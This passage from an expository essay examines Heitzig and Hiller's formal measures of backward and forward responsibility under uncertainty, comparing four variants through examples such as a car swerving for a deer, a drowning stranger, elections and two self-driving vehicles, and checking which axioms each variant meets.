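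They also note that the variant is sensitive to timing. In the tree above, the deer moves or stays after the car has chosen. Suppose instead that the deer is already either fast asleep or awake and about to run, and the car cannot tell which. The formula counts only scenarios that start from the node where the car really is. If the deer is asleep, the guaranteed likelihood before the choice is 0.3, and keeping steady raises it to 1. The car now bears a responsibility of 0.7 for keeping steady, although it knows no more than in the original story.

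### Variant 2: minimax likelihood

This variant uses the worst case. For each strategy, λ is the highest probability of ε over all scenarios, and the minimax likelihood μ is the lowest such worst case that the group can secure:

λ(v, σ) = max over ζ of ℓ(ε | v, σ, ζ)

μ(v) = min over σ of λ(v, σ)

The increase due to an action takes account of what the agent knows. If the agent cannot tell v from some other nodes, the formula uses the one where the action would leave it worst off:

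Δμ(v, a) = max over all v′ in the information set of v of μ(c(v′, a)) − μ(v)

Backward responsibility is again the sum of these increases, and forward responsibility is the largest one available. Heitzig and Hiller assume that the group can plan its later choices and keep to the plan.

In the worst case, keeping steady leads to a certain crash and swerving leads to a crash with probability 0.3. The minimax likelihood before the choice is thus 0.3. Keeping steady raises it to 1, so its backward value is 0.7, while swerving leaves it unchanged, so its backward value is 0. The forward value is 0.7.

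Worst-case reasoning can also let agents escape responsibility. If two people can each throw a stone at a window and neither sees the other, the worst case for each is a broken window whether or not she throws, because the other may throw. Her throw does not make the worst case worse, so this variant assigns her no individual responsibility. Heitzig and Hiller call it too "pessimistic" because it lets an agent ignore the possibility that holding back would have made a difference.

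### Variant 3: maximum shortfall

Both loopholes exist because the formulas look at a single extreme case. Variant 3 goes through the scenarios one at a time. In each, it asks how low the probability of ε could have been if the group had known which scenario it was in:

ω(v, ζ) = min over σ of ℓ(ε | v, σ, ζ)

The shortfall of an action in that scenario is the amount by which it raises this optimum, and the maximum shortfall ϱ is the largest of these amounts:

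Δω(v, ζ, a) = ω(c(v, a), ζ) − ω(v, ζ)

ϱ(v, a) = max over ζ of Δω(v, ζ, a)

Heitzig and Hiller call ϱ the "risk taken" by the action. A scenario here also fixes which node of the information set the agent is actually at, so that c(v, a) leads from that node. Backward responsibility is the sum of ϱ over the group's choices.

If the deer moves, the car's best option is to keep steady, with a crash probability of 0. If the deer stays, the car's best option is to swerve, with a crash probability of 0.3. Keeping steady therefore has a shortfall of 0 if the deer moves and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if it stays. Swerving has a shortfall of 0.3 if the deer moves and 0 if it stays. The backward value is the maximum shortfall, which is 0.7 for keeping steady and 0.3 for swerving.

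Forward responsibility in this variant is the widest range of probabilities that the group's strategies can span in any one scenario:

max over ζ of [ max over σ of ℓ(ε | v, σ, ζ) − min over σ of ℓ(ε | v, σ, ζ) ]

The car can move the probability of a crash between 0 and 0.3 if the deer moves, and between 0.3 and 1 if it stays. The wider range is 0.7, which Heitzig and Hiller describe as the group's influence. They reason that a group that does not know the scenario has to allow for its influence being this large. The function is simpler than the others but, they say, less closely tied to backward responsibility. In a one-off choice, the widest range always equals the largest maximum shortfall. The two can differ once the agent has further decisions ahead, as the passer-by does.

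Under variant 3, the car bears some responsibility whatever it does. Heitzig and Hiller call such assessments "tragic". They arise whenever no strategy is best in every scenario. A well-informed critic could then always describe a case in which the agent should have acted differently.

### Variant 4: negligence

To remove the part of the shortfall that the agent could not have avoided, variant 4 subtracts the smallest maximum shortfall available at that point:

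Δϱ(v, a) = ϱ(v, a) − min over b of ϱ(v, b)

Here b runs over all the actions available at v. Heitzig and Hiller call the result negligence. Backward responsibility is the sum of the group's negligence over its choices, and forward responsibility is the greatest negligence possible at v.

Swerving has the smallest maximum shortfall, 0.3. It therefore has a backward value of 0, keeping steady has a backward value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the forward value is 0.4. A car that swerves and crashes bears no backward-looking responsibility, because every alternative had a larger maximum shortfall.

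| Variant (p = 0.3) | Backward, keep steady | Backward, swerve | Forward | Action with the lower backward value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guaranteed likelihood | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Keep steady |
| 2. Minimax likelihood | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Swerve |
| 3. Maximum shortfall | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Swerve |
| 4. Negligence | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Swerve |

The backward values are the same whether or not the car crashes, because they depend only on what the car did and what it could have known.

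Under variant 1, keeping steady has a value of 0 and swerving a value of p, the probability that swerving fails, so keeping steady comes out better even if swerving is 99% safe. Under variant 2, keeping steady has a value of 1 − p and swerving a value of 0, so swerving comes out better even if it fails 99% of the time. Hardly anyone would follow either rule both when swerving is almost sure to work and when it is almost sure to fail. The maximum shortfalls are 1 − p for keeping steady and p for swerving, so under variants 3 and 4 swerving has the lower value when p is below 0.5, and keeping steady does when p is above 0.5. Hiller and colleagues work through the case in which swerving fails more than half the time, and swerving then counts as negligent under their version of variant 4.

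The formula treats the scenarios symmetrically without assuming that they are equally probable. With two actions and two scenarios of this kind, its threshold of p = 0.5 is the same as that of a driver who thinks the deer is equally likely to stay or move. But if someone splits "the deer moves" into "moves left" and "moves right", with the same consequences, the formula's results stay the same, while a driver who gave equal odds to all three scenarios would switch at one third.

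The forward value in variant 4 is the distance between p and 1 − p, so it falls to 0 at p = 0.5, while the value in variant 3 is still 0.5. The car's choice may still determine whether there is a crash, but neither action is more negligent than the other. The forward value in variant 4 therefore measures how badly an agent could choose given what it knows, and it can be zero even when the stakes are high.

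Heitzig and Hiller also suggest averaging variants 1 and 2 as a compromise. In the deer example, this gives 0.35 for keeping steady and 0.15 for swerving. Both are half the variant 3 values, so here the compromise only rescales variant 3.

### Savage's minimax regret

For a single choice, picking the action with the smallest maximum shortfall is the same as following minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) defines an option's regret in a given state of the world as the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret over all states is smallest.

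To apply this to responsibility, let the scenarios be the states and let the payoff be the probability of avoiding harm, 1 − ℓ. The best payoff in scenario ζ is then 1 − ω(ζ), and the regret of an action with likelihood ℓ is

(1 − ω(ζ)) − (1 − ℓ) = ℓ − ω(ζ),

which is its shortfall. Variant 4 subtracts the same number from every action, so it ranks them in the same order. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use the rule in just this form, with chance averaged out inside each state before the states are compared. They contrast it with minimax loss, which picks the option with the best worst-case expected payoff. With the same payoff, minimax loss is the rule behind variant 2. In a single decision, anyone choosing between variants 2 and 3 is therefore taking sides in a long-standing disagreement among statisticians.

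Minimax regret also has known peculiarities. Halpern and Leung stress that regret depends on the menu, meaning the set of options being compared. Suppose that swerving fails with probability 0.6. The maximum shortfall is then 0.4 for keeping steady and 0.6 for swerving, so minimax regret favours keeping steady. Now add the option of driving along the verge, which is safe if the deer stays but certain to end in a crash if the deer moves, because it would run onto the verge. The lowest achievable probability of a crash when the deer stays drops from 0.6 to 0. The maximum shortfall is now 1 for both keeping steady and driving along the verge, but still 0.6 for swerving, so adding an option that the car should not take has made swerving better than keeping steady.

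Decision theorists often regard such reversals as a defect in a theory of preference. They seem less troubling in a theory of responsibility, where an agent's alternatives are supposed to matter. For example, hitting a deer is a worse failure if the driver had a perfectly safe way around it.

Allowing randomisation leads to a result that is harder to accept. Lim and Park let the decision maker randomise, as is usual in statistics. In a game tree, a modeller can represent this by adding an action that leads to a chance node. Suppose, with p = 0.3 again, that the car can use a random number generator to keep steady with probability 0.3 and swerve with probability 0.7. If the deer moves, the car crashes with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the deer stays, it crashes with probability 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.51, which exceeds the optimum of 0.3 by 0.21. The maximum shortfall of randomising is thus 0.21,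 lower than the 0.3 for swerving. Under variant 4, a car that simply swerves is now negligent to degree 0.09 because it did not use the random number generator. Yet randomising raises the worst-case probability of a crash from 0.3 to 0.51, and it is hard to imagine a court blaming a driver for not doing it.

The match with minimax regret is exact only for a single choice. In a sequence of choices, Heitzig and Hiller compare each action with what is still possible at that point. Halpern and Leung discuss whether the menu should also include forgone opportunities, which are plans that the agent's earlier actions have ruled out. They show that the answer can change what a regret-minimising agent does.

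### One vote among many

Refusing to assign probabilities to other people's choices has its largest effects in groups. Heitzig and Hiller consider an election in which an odd number of voters choose between an acceptable option and a harmful one, U. Under variants 1 and 2, a person who votes for U bears no individual responsibility, because her vote changes neither the best case nor the worst case. Under variants 3 and 4, her responsibility is 1, because the other votes could be evenly split, in which case hers decides the election.

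This result doesn't depend on how the others actually vote or on opinion polls. Even if polls predict a landslide for U, a voter's responsibility to help prevent it is undiminished in every variant. An account that allowed probabilities would give quite different results. If 100 other voters each decided by tossing a fair coin, the probability of an even split would be about 0.08, and it would be far lower if most of them leaned the same way. Someone who votes for U in a safe district is either fully responsible or hardly responsible, depending on whether we allow her to reason from such probabilities.

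In the lottery vote, one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome. Each of the N voters controls 1/N of the probability whatever the others do, so a vote for U has a value of 1/N under all four variants. Other people's votes are as ambiguous as before, but this ambiguity no longer affects how much difference a single vote makes.

Heitzig and Hiller apply the same reasoning to a simplified climate assembly, in which countries each propose a cap on global emissions and the median proposal becomes binding. A higher cap makes it more likely that, say, an ice sheet will pass a point of no return. Suppose one of many countries proposes a cap that would bring this probability to 0.2. Under variants 3 and 4, the country's backward responsibility is 0.2, even if the median turns out to be much lower. Under variants 1 and 2, it is 0, since no single country can guarantee anything.

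When Mu and Najib compute an agent's contribution to an outcome, they instead assume that everyone outside the coalition acts to make the outcome as unlikely as possible. This is the optimistic assumption behind guaranteed likelihood, but they then use the Shapley value to divide the responsibility. Heitzig and Hiller do not divide responsibility, so if 60 people vote for U, variants 3 and 4 give each of them a value of 1, not 1/60.

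This may look like counting the same harm 60 times, an objection Vallentyne also faces in the case of two gunmen who fire at a victim simultaneously, each with a fatal shot. If each had a 1% disposition to fire, the victim's probability of being shot was about 2% beforehand, and each gunman raised it to 100%. Vallentyne holds both almost fully responsible. He denies that this is double counting, because each increase is the difference between the probability before one person's choice and the probability after it, and the two should not be added together. But if one gunman fires first, Vallentyne holds him alone responsible for the death, since the victim was already certain to die when the other chose to fire. Under variants 3 and 4, a second gunman who could not know about the first shot would still have a value of 1.

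### The passer-by's numbers

The passer-by's tree has only one scenario, so the best case, the worst case and the view with hindsight are the same, and variants 1, 2 and 3 use the same probabilities. Variant 4 gives the same result because she always has an action with a shortfall of 0, so the variant subtracts nothing.

Before her first choice, the lowest attainable probability of death is 0, because she can go in at once. Hesitating raises it to 0.3, the probability that it will then be too late to help. If she gets a second chance, the lowest attainable probability is 0 again. Helping keeps it at 0, while walking on raises it to 1.

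| What happened | Strict causation | Variants 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| She went in at once | 0 | 0 |
| She hesitated and it was too late | 0 | 0.3 |
| She hesitated, then saved the stranger | 0 | 0.3 |
| She hesitated, then walked on | 1 | 1.3 |

In the second and third rows, hesitating was her only blameworthy choice, and Heitzig and Hiller assign it the same value regardless of luck. Vallentyne would distinguish two senses of responsibility. In what he calls the narrow sense, which depends only on an agent's mental states, she is equally responsible in both cases. In the broad sense, which concerns events in the world, she can be responsible for a death only if someone died. He thinks people usually mean the broad sense when they ask who should compensate whom. The value of 0.3 for a successful rescue seems suitable for judging her conduct, but a court could not use it to award damages,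 because there would be no victim to compensate.

In variants 1, 2 and 4, her forward responsibility at the first choice is 0.3, the most harm that this one choice can make unavoidable. In variant 3 it is 1, because her strategies range from certain rescue to certain death. At the second choice it is 1 in all four variants.

The value of 0.3 is based on the assumption that she will help later if she can. If a second chance were almost guaranteed, the value would be close to 0, which makes sense as a measure of how urgent it is to act now. But an onlooker who doubts that she will ever help would find 0 strange while someone is drowning. The value of 1 correctly reflects that the stranger's life depends on her, but it would be the same if she had an hour to decide, so it doesn't measure urgency.

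### Responsibility above 1

The value of 1.3 is the sum of two increases in the lowest attainable probability of death, not itself a probability. The lowest attainable probability rises from 0 to 0.3 when she hesitates, falls back to 0 when she is lucky enough to get a second chance, and rises to 1 when she walks on. The net change is only 1, but Heitzig and Hiller do not subtract the 0.3 decrease because it was due to luck.

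They also want the value to be higher for someone who passes up an extra chance. A passer-by who has only one opportunity and walks on has a value of 1, so the one who refuses twice comes out worse, which fits the view that she failed twice. But both in effect planned to let the stranger die, and either plan leads to one certain death. Averaging over chance removes the difference. "Hesitate, then walk on" yields 0.3 with probability 0.3 and 1.3 with probability 0.7, for an average of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.3 = 1.

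Voting can raise the total further. Heitzig and Hiller describe a vote in which U first runs against an amended version of itself and, if it wins, against another acceptable option. Someone who votes for U in both rounds has a backward responsibility of 2 under variants 3 and 4, one for each time her vote might have been decisive.

Hiller and colleagues look for ways to combine the values of single choices without exceeding 1. Taking the average does not work well. The passer-by who hesitates and then helps would score 0.15, because her later good deed lowers the average, while the one who never got a second chance would score 0.3. Taking the maximum does not account for repetition. If an operator twice ignores a machine's warning, each time with a 90% chance of disaster, the maximum is 0.9, the same as for ignoring it once.

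They prefer a modified product. If the single values are r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Each new choice adds its own value multiplied by the gap between the total so far and 1. The operator's first mistake contributes 0.9 and the second contributes 90% of the remaining 0.1, for a total of 0.99 instead of the 1.8 that simple addition would give. The passer-by scores 0.3 if she helps late or comes too late, and 1 − 0.7 × 0 = 1 if she refuses twice. Hiller and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the values within these bounds satisfies four conditions they consider attractive. One of these conditions is that the total must be 1 if any single choice has a value of 1.

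That condition removes the distinction between refusing once and refusing twice, since both now score 1. No formula can restore it, because if refusing a single, certain rescue already gets the highest possible value, nothing worse can score higher. Anyone who thinks the passer-by who refused twice did something worse has to either accept values above 1 or assign less than full responsibility to the one who refused her only chance.

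## Which conditions should a measure of responsibility meet, and can one measure meet them all?

The case of the passer-by who refuses two rescues shows that reasonable conditions on a measure of responsibility can conflict. Heitzig and Hiller look for such conflicts systematically, using the axiomatic method from social choice theory. Researchers in that field list properties, or axioms, that a good voting rule should have and check which rules have them. Heitzig and Hiller do the same for measures of responsibility. Whenever a measure fails an axiom, there is a case in which it gives a doubtful result, and readers can judge how much that result matters.

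All the variants meet some basic conditions. For example, they treat agents alike regardless of their names, and the measured responsibility stays the same if a modeller splits one possibility into two identical copies. They also treat other people's choices as ambiguity and a group as a single agent. Heitzig and Hiller point out that these last two conditions rule out splitting a group's responsibility equally among its members, or using any index that counts agents or groups.

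Eight further conditions separate the variants:

- No responsibility voids: in a tree without chance or ambiguity, if ε happens although it was avoidable, at least one group bears some backward responsibility.
- No unavoidable backward responsibility: every group has a strategy that is certain to leave it with a backward responsibility of 0.
- Bounded forward responsibility: a group's forward responsibility never exceeds the highest backward responsibility it could still come to bear.
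- Group-size monotonicity: adding members to a group never lowers its responsibility.
- Independence of nested decisions: if an agent makes two fully informed choices in direct succession, a modeller may draw them as one choice without changing the result.
- Independence of ambiguity timing: it makes no difference whether nature settles an unknown fact just before the agent's choice or just after it.
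- Empty gun: someone who shoots at a prisoner bears full backward responsibility even if the gun, unknown to her, was not loaded.
- Second stone: someone who throws a stone through a window bears full backward responsibility even if another person's stone would have broken it anyway.

The table gives the results that Heitzig and Hiller published. An asterisk marks an entry that their own formulas contradict.

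| Condition | Strict causation | 1. Guaranteed likelihood | 2. Minimax likelihood | 3. Maximum shortfall | 4. Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voids | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | No |
| No unavoidable responsibility | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | No | Yes |
| Bounded forward responsibility | – | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes |
| Group-size monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nested decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
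| Ambiguity timing | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty gun | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second stone | Yes* | Yes* | No | Yes | Yes |

Heitzig and Hiller conclude that each condition is met by at least one variant, but no variant meets them all. This remains true after the corrections. The conditions may still be compatible, since someone might invent a measure that meets them all. Heitzig and Hiller leave open which sets of conditions no measure could meet together.

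### The cases behind the failures

Variants 3 and 4 fail the condition on nested decisions in a modified version of the drowning case. A former lifeguard passes a stranger who seems to be having a heart attack. The stranger will survive if she helps at once. If she hesitates, she can still try to help, but nobody can say how likely late help is to work. Suppose she hesitates and then walks on. Under variant 3, hesitating has a maximum shortfall of 1 because late help might be useless, and walking on has a maximum shortfall of 1 because late help might have worked. Her total is 2, but the same conduct scores 1 if the modeller represents it as a single choice between helping now, helping late and walking on. Variant 4 gives the same numbers because she always has an option without a shortfall.

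Even if two failures deserve a harsher verdict than one, this does not quite justify the total of 2, because the first 1 comes from a scenario in which late help fails and the second from a scenario in which it succeeds, and at most one of these scenarios can be true.

Variant 1 fails the timing condition, as the sleeping deer example showed, and so does strict causation. Under both measures, a shooter who kills a prisoner scores 1 if the gun was certain to fire when she made her choice, but 0 if it might still have jammed after she pulled the trigger. Variant 2 is not sensitive to timing, because its worst case covers the whole information set. Heitzig and Hiller prove this, although they say the opposite in their discussion.

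Group-size monotonicity fails in a simple election where one of five voters votes for the harmful option U and the other four vote against it. Under variants 3 and 4, the voter for U scores 1, because the others might have split two to two. All five voters together score 0, because as a group they ensured that U lost. Under variant 2, she scores 0 alone, she and two of the others score 1 as a group, and all five again score 0. This seems the least worrying of the failures. Anyone who holds a person responsible for taking a risk that others made harmless has a reason to judge a group more leniently when it includes those others.

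Heitzig and Hiller treat variant 3 as failing bounded forward responsibility, but they give no counterexample, and none exists. Consider the case where the group follows its worst strategy in the scenario where its strategies span the widest range of probabilities of ε. Each time one of its choices raises the lowest attainable probability of ε, its backward responsibility grows by at least that increase. Chance never raises this lowest probability on average. The group's average backward responsibility is therefore at least as large as the range, and its backward responsibility must be at least that average in at least one outcome. For example, the passer-by's forward responsibility under variant 3 is 1, and the plan "hesitate, then walk on" gives her an average backward responsibility of exactly 1.

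Some measures fail the condition on unavoidable responsibility in a stylised version of the climate problem as it looked in the 1970s. Humanity can heat up the Earth or not, and does not know whether it faces dangerous warming or an ice age. Each choice is right in one scenario and disastrous in the other. Variant 3 gives both choices a score of 1, even if humanity guesses correctly, and variant 4 gives both a score of 0, even if it guesses wrongly. Under strict causation and variant 1, a wrong guess scores 1 and a correct guess 0. Since humanity has to choose without knowing which scenario it is in, neither choice guarantees a score of 0. Strict causation and variant 1 therefore fail the condition, although Heitzig and Hiller say they meet it.

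### The empty gun, the second stone and moral luck

When someone shoots at a prisoner with an empty gun, the lowest attainable probability of death stays at 0, so variant 1 assigns the shooter no responsibility. But the shooter does not know the gun is empty. In the worst case, where it is loaded, shooting raises that probability from 0 to 1, so variant 2 assigns her full responsibility.

Variants 1 and 2 swap verdicts in the window example. Someone throws a stone and breaks the window, and a moment later a second person, who did not see the first, throws another. The first throw raises the lowest attainable probability of a broken window from 0 to 1, so the first thrower has full responsibility under variant 1. Under variant 2 she has none, since the worst case was a broken window whatever she did. Variants 3 and 4 assign full responsibility in both examples because they include the scenario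 in which the gun is loaded and the one in which nobody else throws, and in each of these the agent's action determines whether the harm occurs.

The result for variant 1 depends on who throws first. If the other person has already thrown, the window is certain to break, and a second stone can't make that more likely. Heitzig and Hiller say that somebody may already have thrown the other stone, yet they still say that variant 1 assigns full responsibility. Its formula does so only for the earlier thrower, as does strict causation. Since neither thrower can see the other, the order seems a poor reason to judge them differently.

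Heitzig and Hiller note that three other conditions together imply that the shooter with the empty gun is fully responsible. The first is that shooting and killing the prisoner carries full responsibility, the second is the timing condition, and the third is that outcomes have the same backward responsibility if the same choices at the same decision nodes led to them. By the first condition, a shooter who kills the prisoner scores 1. If we redraw the tree so that nature settles whether the gun is loaded only after she has pulled the trigger, she still scores 1 by the timing condition. In the new tree, the prisoner's death and his survival follow from the same choice, so by the third condition she would also score 1 if he lived. The timing condition then lets us move the ambiguity back to its original place, so the shooter with the empty gun scores 1 as well. Anyone who wants to judge her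 more mildly has to reject one of the three conditions, and the natural candidate is the third, which makes later luck irrelevant.

Heitzig and Hiller cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1979 essay *Moral Luck* in support of disregarding factors outside a person's control. But in the passage they quote, Nagel also warned that if we judged people only for what they control, we would lose most of the moral judgements we find natural. Control over one's actions also depends on luck, such as whether one ever meets a drowning stranger.

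Even under variants 3 and 4, scores depend partly on luck. If two passers-by both plan to hesitate and then walk on, but only one happens to get a second chance, one scores 0.3 and the other 1.3.

There is also a case for letting actual results count. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009, published in *Mind* in 2012), Braham and van Hees argue that someone is responsible for an outcome only if she made an autonomous choice, her conduct helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to act otherwise. Conduct passes their test for causation if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. A stone that is enough to break the window passes even if another stone was on its way. Pulling the trigger of the empty gun fails because no one died, so the shooter is not responsible for a death, though she may be a terrible person.

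Hiller and colleagues accommodate both views by separating causing harm from raising its probability, as the legal philosopher Michael Moore had already suggested. The shooter who kills is then responsible for both, and the shooter with the empty gun only for raising the probability. This seems the most reasonable interpretation of the numbers. But it also means that a score of 1 under variants 3 and 4 doesn't capture all of a shooter's responsibility, and neither paper explains how to add the part that depends on results.

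### When nobody is responsible

Two self-driving vehicles approach each other on a two-lane road. They will crash unless both move to their own right or both to their own left, and neither can find out in time what the other is doing. Hiller and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to avoid both voids and unavoidable responsibility. If the vehicles crash, each scores 1 under variant 3, as it would have if they had passed safely. Moving left was no more negligent than moving right, so under variant 4 each scores 0 and no individual is responsible for the crash, although it was avoidable.

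Heitzig and Hiller contradict themselves on whether the pair is responsible as a group. Their table lists variants 2 and 4 as failing the condition on voids, which concerns groups, but they say in their discussion that both variants always hold some group responsible, and that voids for individuals are therefore not a serious problem. The answer depends on whether the members of a group share what they know, as Baier and colleagues assume. If they do, the vehicle that moves second knows what the first has done, so moving the wrong way is negligent and the pair scores 1 under variant 4. If they do not, both of the second vehicle's actions have the same maximum shortfall, so neither is negligent. The pair then scores 0, and no individual or group is responsible. Heitzig and Hiller's trees do not assume shared knowledge, so their table is right about variant 4.

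It is wrong about variant 2. On any path to an avoidable ε, the minimax likelihood for the group of all agents rises from 0 to 1, and without chance or ambiguity, only the group's own choices can have raised it. Some group is therefore always responsible. However, variant 2 avoids voids for groups by making responsibility unavoidable for some of them, including the pair of vehicles. Once the first vehicle has moved in either direction, the second has to guess, and the worst case is a crash. The pair already scores 1 at that point, even if the vehicles then pass each other safely.

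Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, describe a milder version of this case. Two friends have arranged to meet but forgot to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither is responsible for missing the other, because going to the other place would have been just as likely to fail. Variant 4 gives the same answer for a different reason. Braham and van Hees compare probabilities and suppose that the two venues are equally likely. If one friend went to the station despite having good reason to expect the other at the café, Braham and van Hees could hold her responsible. Heitzig and Hiller could not, because they do not let agents reason from probabilities of other people's choices.

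Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) that the only uncertainty in Braham and van Hees's model is about what other agents will do. Once everyone has chosen a strategy, the outcome is fixed. Braham and van Hees's model therefore cannot represent the 0.3 probability in the drowning stranger example, while Heitzig and Hiller designed theirs for such cases.

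Braham and van Hees call an outcome a void if no individual is responsible for it, even if a group is. Their main result is that a large class of decision procedures without a dictator can rule out voids only by allowing what they call fragmentation, in which people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

A hiring committee's vote illustrates fragmentation. Two of the candidates, Ben and Alice, are social choice theorists, and the third, Charlie, is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, because she helped bring about the tie and could have made that outcome less likely by voting for Charlie. But she is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because her vote for Alice made that as unlikely as she could. The member who voted for Charlie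 is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

Heitzig and Hiller's measures cannot show this pattern in one calculation, because each calculation concerns a single event ε. A modeller would have to run one calculation for "the committee hires a man" and another for "the committee hires a social choice theorist". This seems to be more a difference in the question than a disagreement. If all that matters is whether the fish in a lake survive, there is no second feature for anyone to be responsible for, so the responsibility void remains.

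Changing the procedure may help more than changing the measure. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) examines a case in which three factories' decisions determine whether a lake's fish survive. It uses a form of counterfactual responsibility that requires the agent to have had a strategy to prevent the harm, and concludes that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst way to secure individual responsibility in this case. When all three factories decide at once, each may truthfully say that it could not have been sure of saving the fish, whereas a factory that decides last and sees what the others have done may know that the fish depend on it.

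### Conditions that no measure can meet together

Hiller and colleagues take up the question that Heitzig and Hiller left open. They first look at the value that a measure gives to a single choice, and consider three conditions:

- An action has the value 0 if it is certain to end well and every alternative is certain to end badly.
- An action has the value 1 if it is certain to end badly and every alternative is certain to end well.
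- The same action has the same value throughout an information set.

No measure can meet all three conditions, as the example of the two vehicles shows. If the first vehicle has moved to its left, the second avoids a crash only by moving left, so moving left must have the value 0. If the first has moved to its right, moving left causes the crash and must have the value 1. But the second vehicle cannot tell these situations apart, so moving left must have the same value in both.

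A measure can meet any two of the conditions. Variant 1 does not meet the third, because it judges the vehicle by facts the vehicle could not know. Variant 3 does not meet the first, so a correct guess still scores 1, and variant 4 does not meet the second, so a wrong guess scores 0. Hiller and colleagues find it hard to justify giving up the third condition, because responsibility should not depend on facts outside the agent's knowledge, so variants 3 and 4 remain.

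They then prove two similar results for the total backward responsibility at an outcome. A measure that gives the same value throughout an information set and never makes responsibility unavoidable cannot also assign the value 1 to every action that is certain to do avoidable harm. Nor can it rule out voids, even if it is allowed to hold groups responsible. In the vehicle example, every group needs a strategy that scores 0. Left and right are mirror images, so if one direction scores 0, the other must too. Nobody is then responsible for the crash, alone or as part of the pair.

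The argument about voids relies on this symmetry. Suppose the law requires drivers to keep right, and a measure assigns responsibility only to vehicles that move left. Each vehicle can then avoid responsibility by moving right, every crash involves a vehicle that moved left, and no vehicle's score depends on anything it couldn't know. The measure meets all the conditions in this example, but only because it treats two actions with mirror-image consequences differently. Heitzig and Hiller exclude such measures by requiring that actions matter only through their consequences. Traffic laws do make such distinctions, so people can sometimes remove a void by agreeing on a rule beforehand.

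Without such a rule, one has to choose which condition to give up. Hiller and colleagues recommend two measures, which combine the modified product with either variant 3 or variant 4. The measure with variant 3 has no voids but sometimes makes responsibility unavoidable, while the one with variant 4 keeps responsibility avoidable but sometimes has voids. Variant 4 seems better for deciding whom to punish, since it is unfair to punish someone who had no better option. Variant 3 is useful for checking the design of a road system before anyone uses it, since a score of 1 for both vehicles is a warning that something is missing.

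Hiller and colleagues also claim that variant 1 prevents voids and keeps responsibility avoidable, reasoning that an agent always has some action with the value 0. But the second vehicle can't tell two situations apart, so its strategy has to choose the same action in both, and the action with the value 0 is different in each. Variant 1 therefore prevents the void by making responsibility unavoidable for whichever vehicle the modeller drew second.

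### What the measures imply for voting

Variants 3 and 4, which hold every single voter for U fully responsible in a two-option election, have a slightly more complicated rule for groups. Let N be the odd number of voters, and consider a group of m voters of whom u vote for U. The group scores 1 if

u > max(m − N/2, 0),

and 0 otherwise. A group that is too small to decide the election scores 1 as soon as one member votes for U. A majority group scores 1 only if too few of its members vote against U to be sure of stopping it. Variant 2 has the same rule for majority groups but gives minorities 0. Under variant 1, a group scores 1 only if more than half of all voters belong to it and vote for U.

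Heitzig and Hiller designed variants 3 and 4 partly so that a single voter would be held fully responsible, because they think that even a voter who cannot be sure of deciding the election has a responsibility to oppose U. The value of 1 makes sense as a measure of the worst that her vote could do. But a dictator who imposes U on a hundred million people also scores 1, as does each person in that country who votes for U in an ordinary election. Most people would say that the dictator is more responsible, and a measure of *degrees* of responsibility ought to distinguish the dictator from the voters.

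One remedy is to divide the responsibility. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to share out a group's blame, and notes Ferey and Dehez's finding that a similar division agrees with some earlier case law. But Heitzig and Hiller object that if two people shoot someone at the same moment, each seems more than half as responsible as a lone gunman. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* also cites a 1968 argument by the philosopher Cooper that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members. Shares are needed when several people must pay a fixed sum in damages, but they are less suitable for telling a voter how carefully she should choose. The score of 1 is therefore a flaw if it is meant as her share of the result, but it is defensible as a warning about what she may have put at stake.

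The problem disappears in the lottery vote, which social choice theorists call random dictator. A group of m of the N voters has a forward responsibility of m/N under all four graded variants, and a backward responsibility of u/N if u of its members vote for U. With 100 voters, a group of 20 has a forward responsibility of 0.2, and a backward responsibility of 0.15 if 15 of them vote for U. The members' scores add up to the group's score because each ballot controls a fixed share of the probability.

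When countries set an emissions cap by median vote, the score depends on the probability that a proposed cap would let the ice sheet pass its point of no return. Under variants 3 and 4, the *highest* cap proposed by any member of a minority bloc determines the bloc's degree of responsibility. Suppose there are 101 countries, and nine members of a bloc of ten propose a cap with a probability of 0.02 while the tenth proposes one with a probability of 0.2. The bloc scores 0.2, because the other countries' proposals could make the tenth member's cap the median. If the bloc had 60 members and 59 of them proposed the stricter cap, it would score 0.02, because those 59 would be a majority. A minority bloc therefore has a strong reason to restrain its least careful member.

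Variants 3 and 4 give different scores when there are two or more acceptable options and the option with the most votes wins. A bloc of ten among 101 voters cannot know which acceptable option will be U's strongest rival. Any way of voting might turn out to be the wrong one, so variant 3 gives the bloc a score of 1 whatever it does. Variant 4 subtracts this unavoidable part and gives it 0, even if all ten vote for U. Both scores are unattractive, but variant 4's is worse because voting for a harmful option is clearly different from backing the wrong rival. Approval voting, in which voters may support as many options as they like, solves the problem because the bloc can approve everything except U, which is never worse than any other way of voting. Under both variants, the bloc then scores 0 if it does this and 1 if all its members approve only U.

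In the two-round amendment vote, a single voter who supports U both times scores 2 under variants 3 and 4. A majority group whose members all do the same scores only 1, even though its votes guarantee that U is adopted. The group can still stop U in the second round, so its first-round votes do not count against it.

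## Is responsibility for a strategy the sum of the responsibility for its choices?

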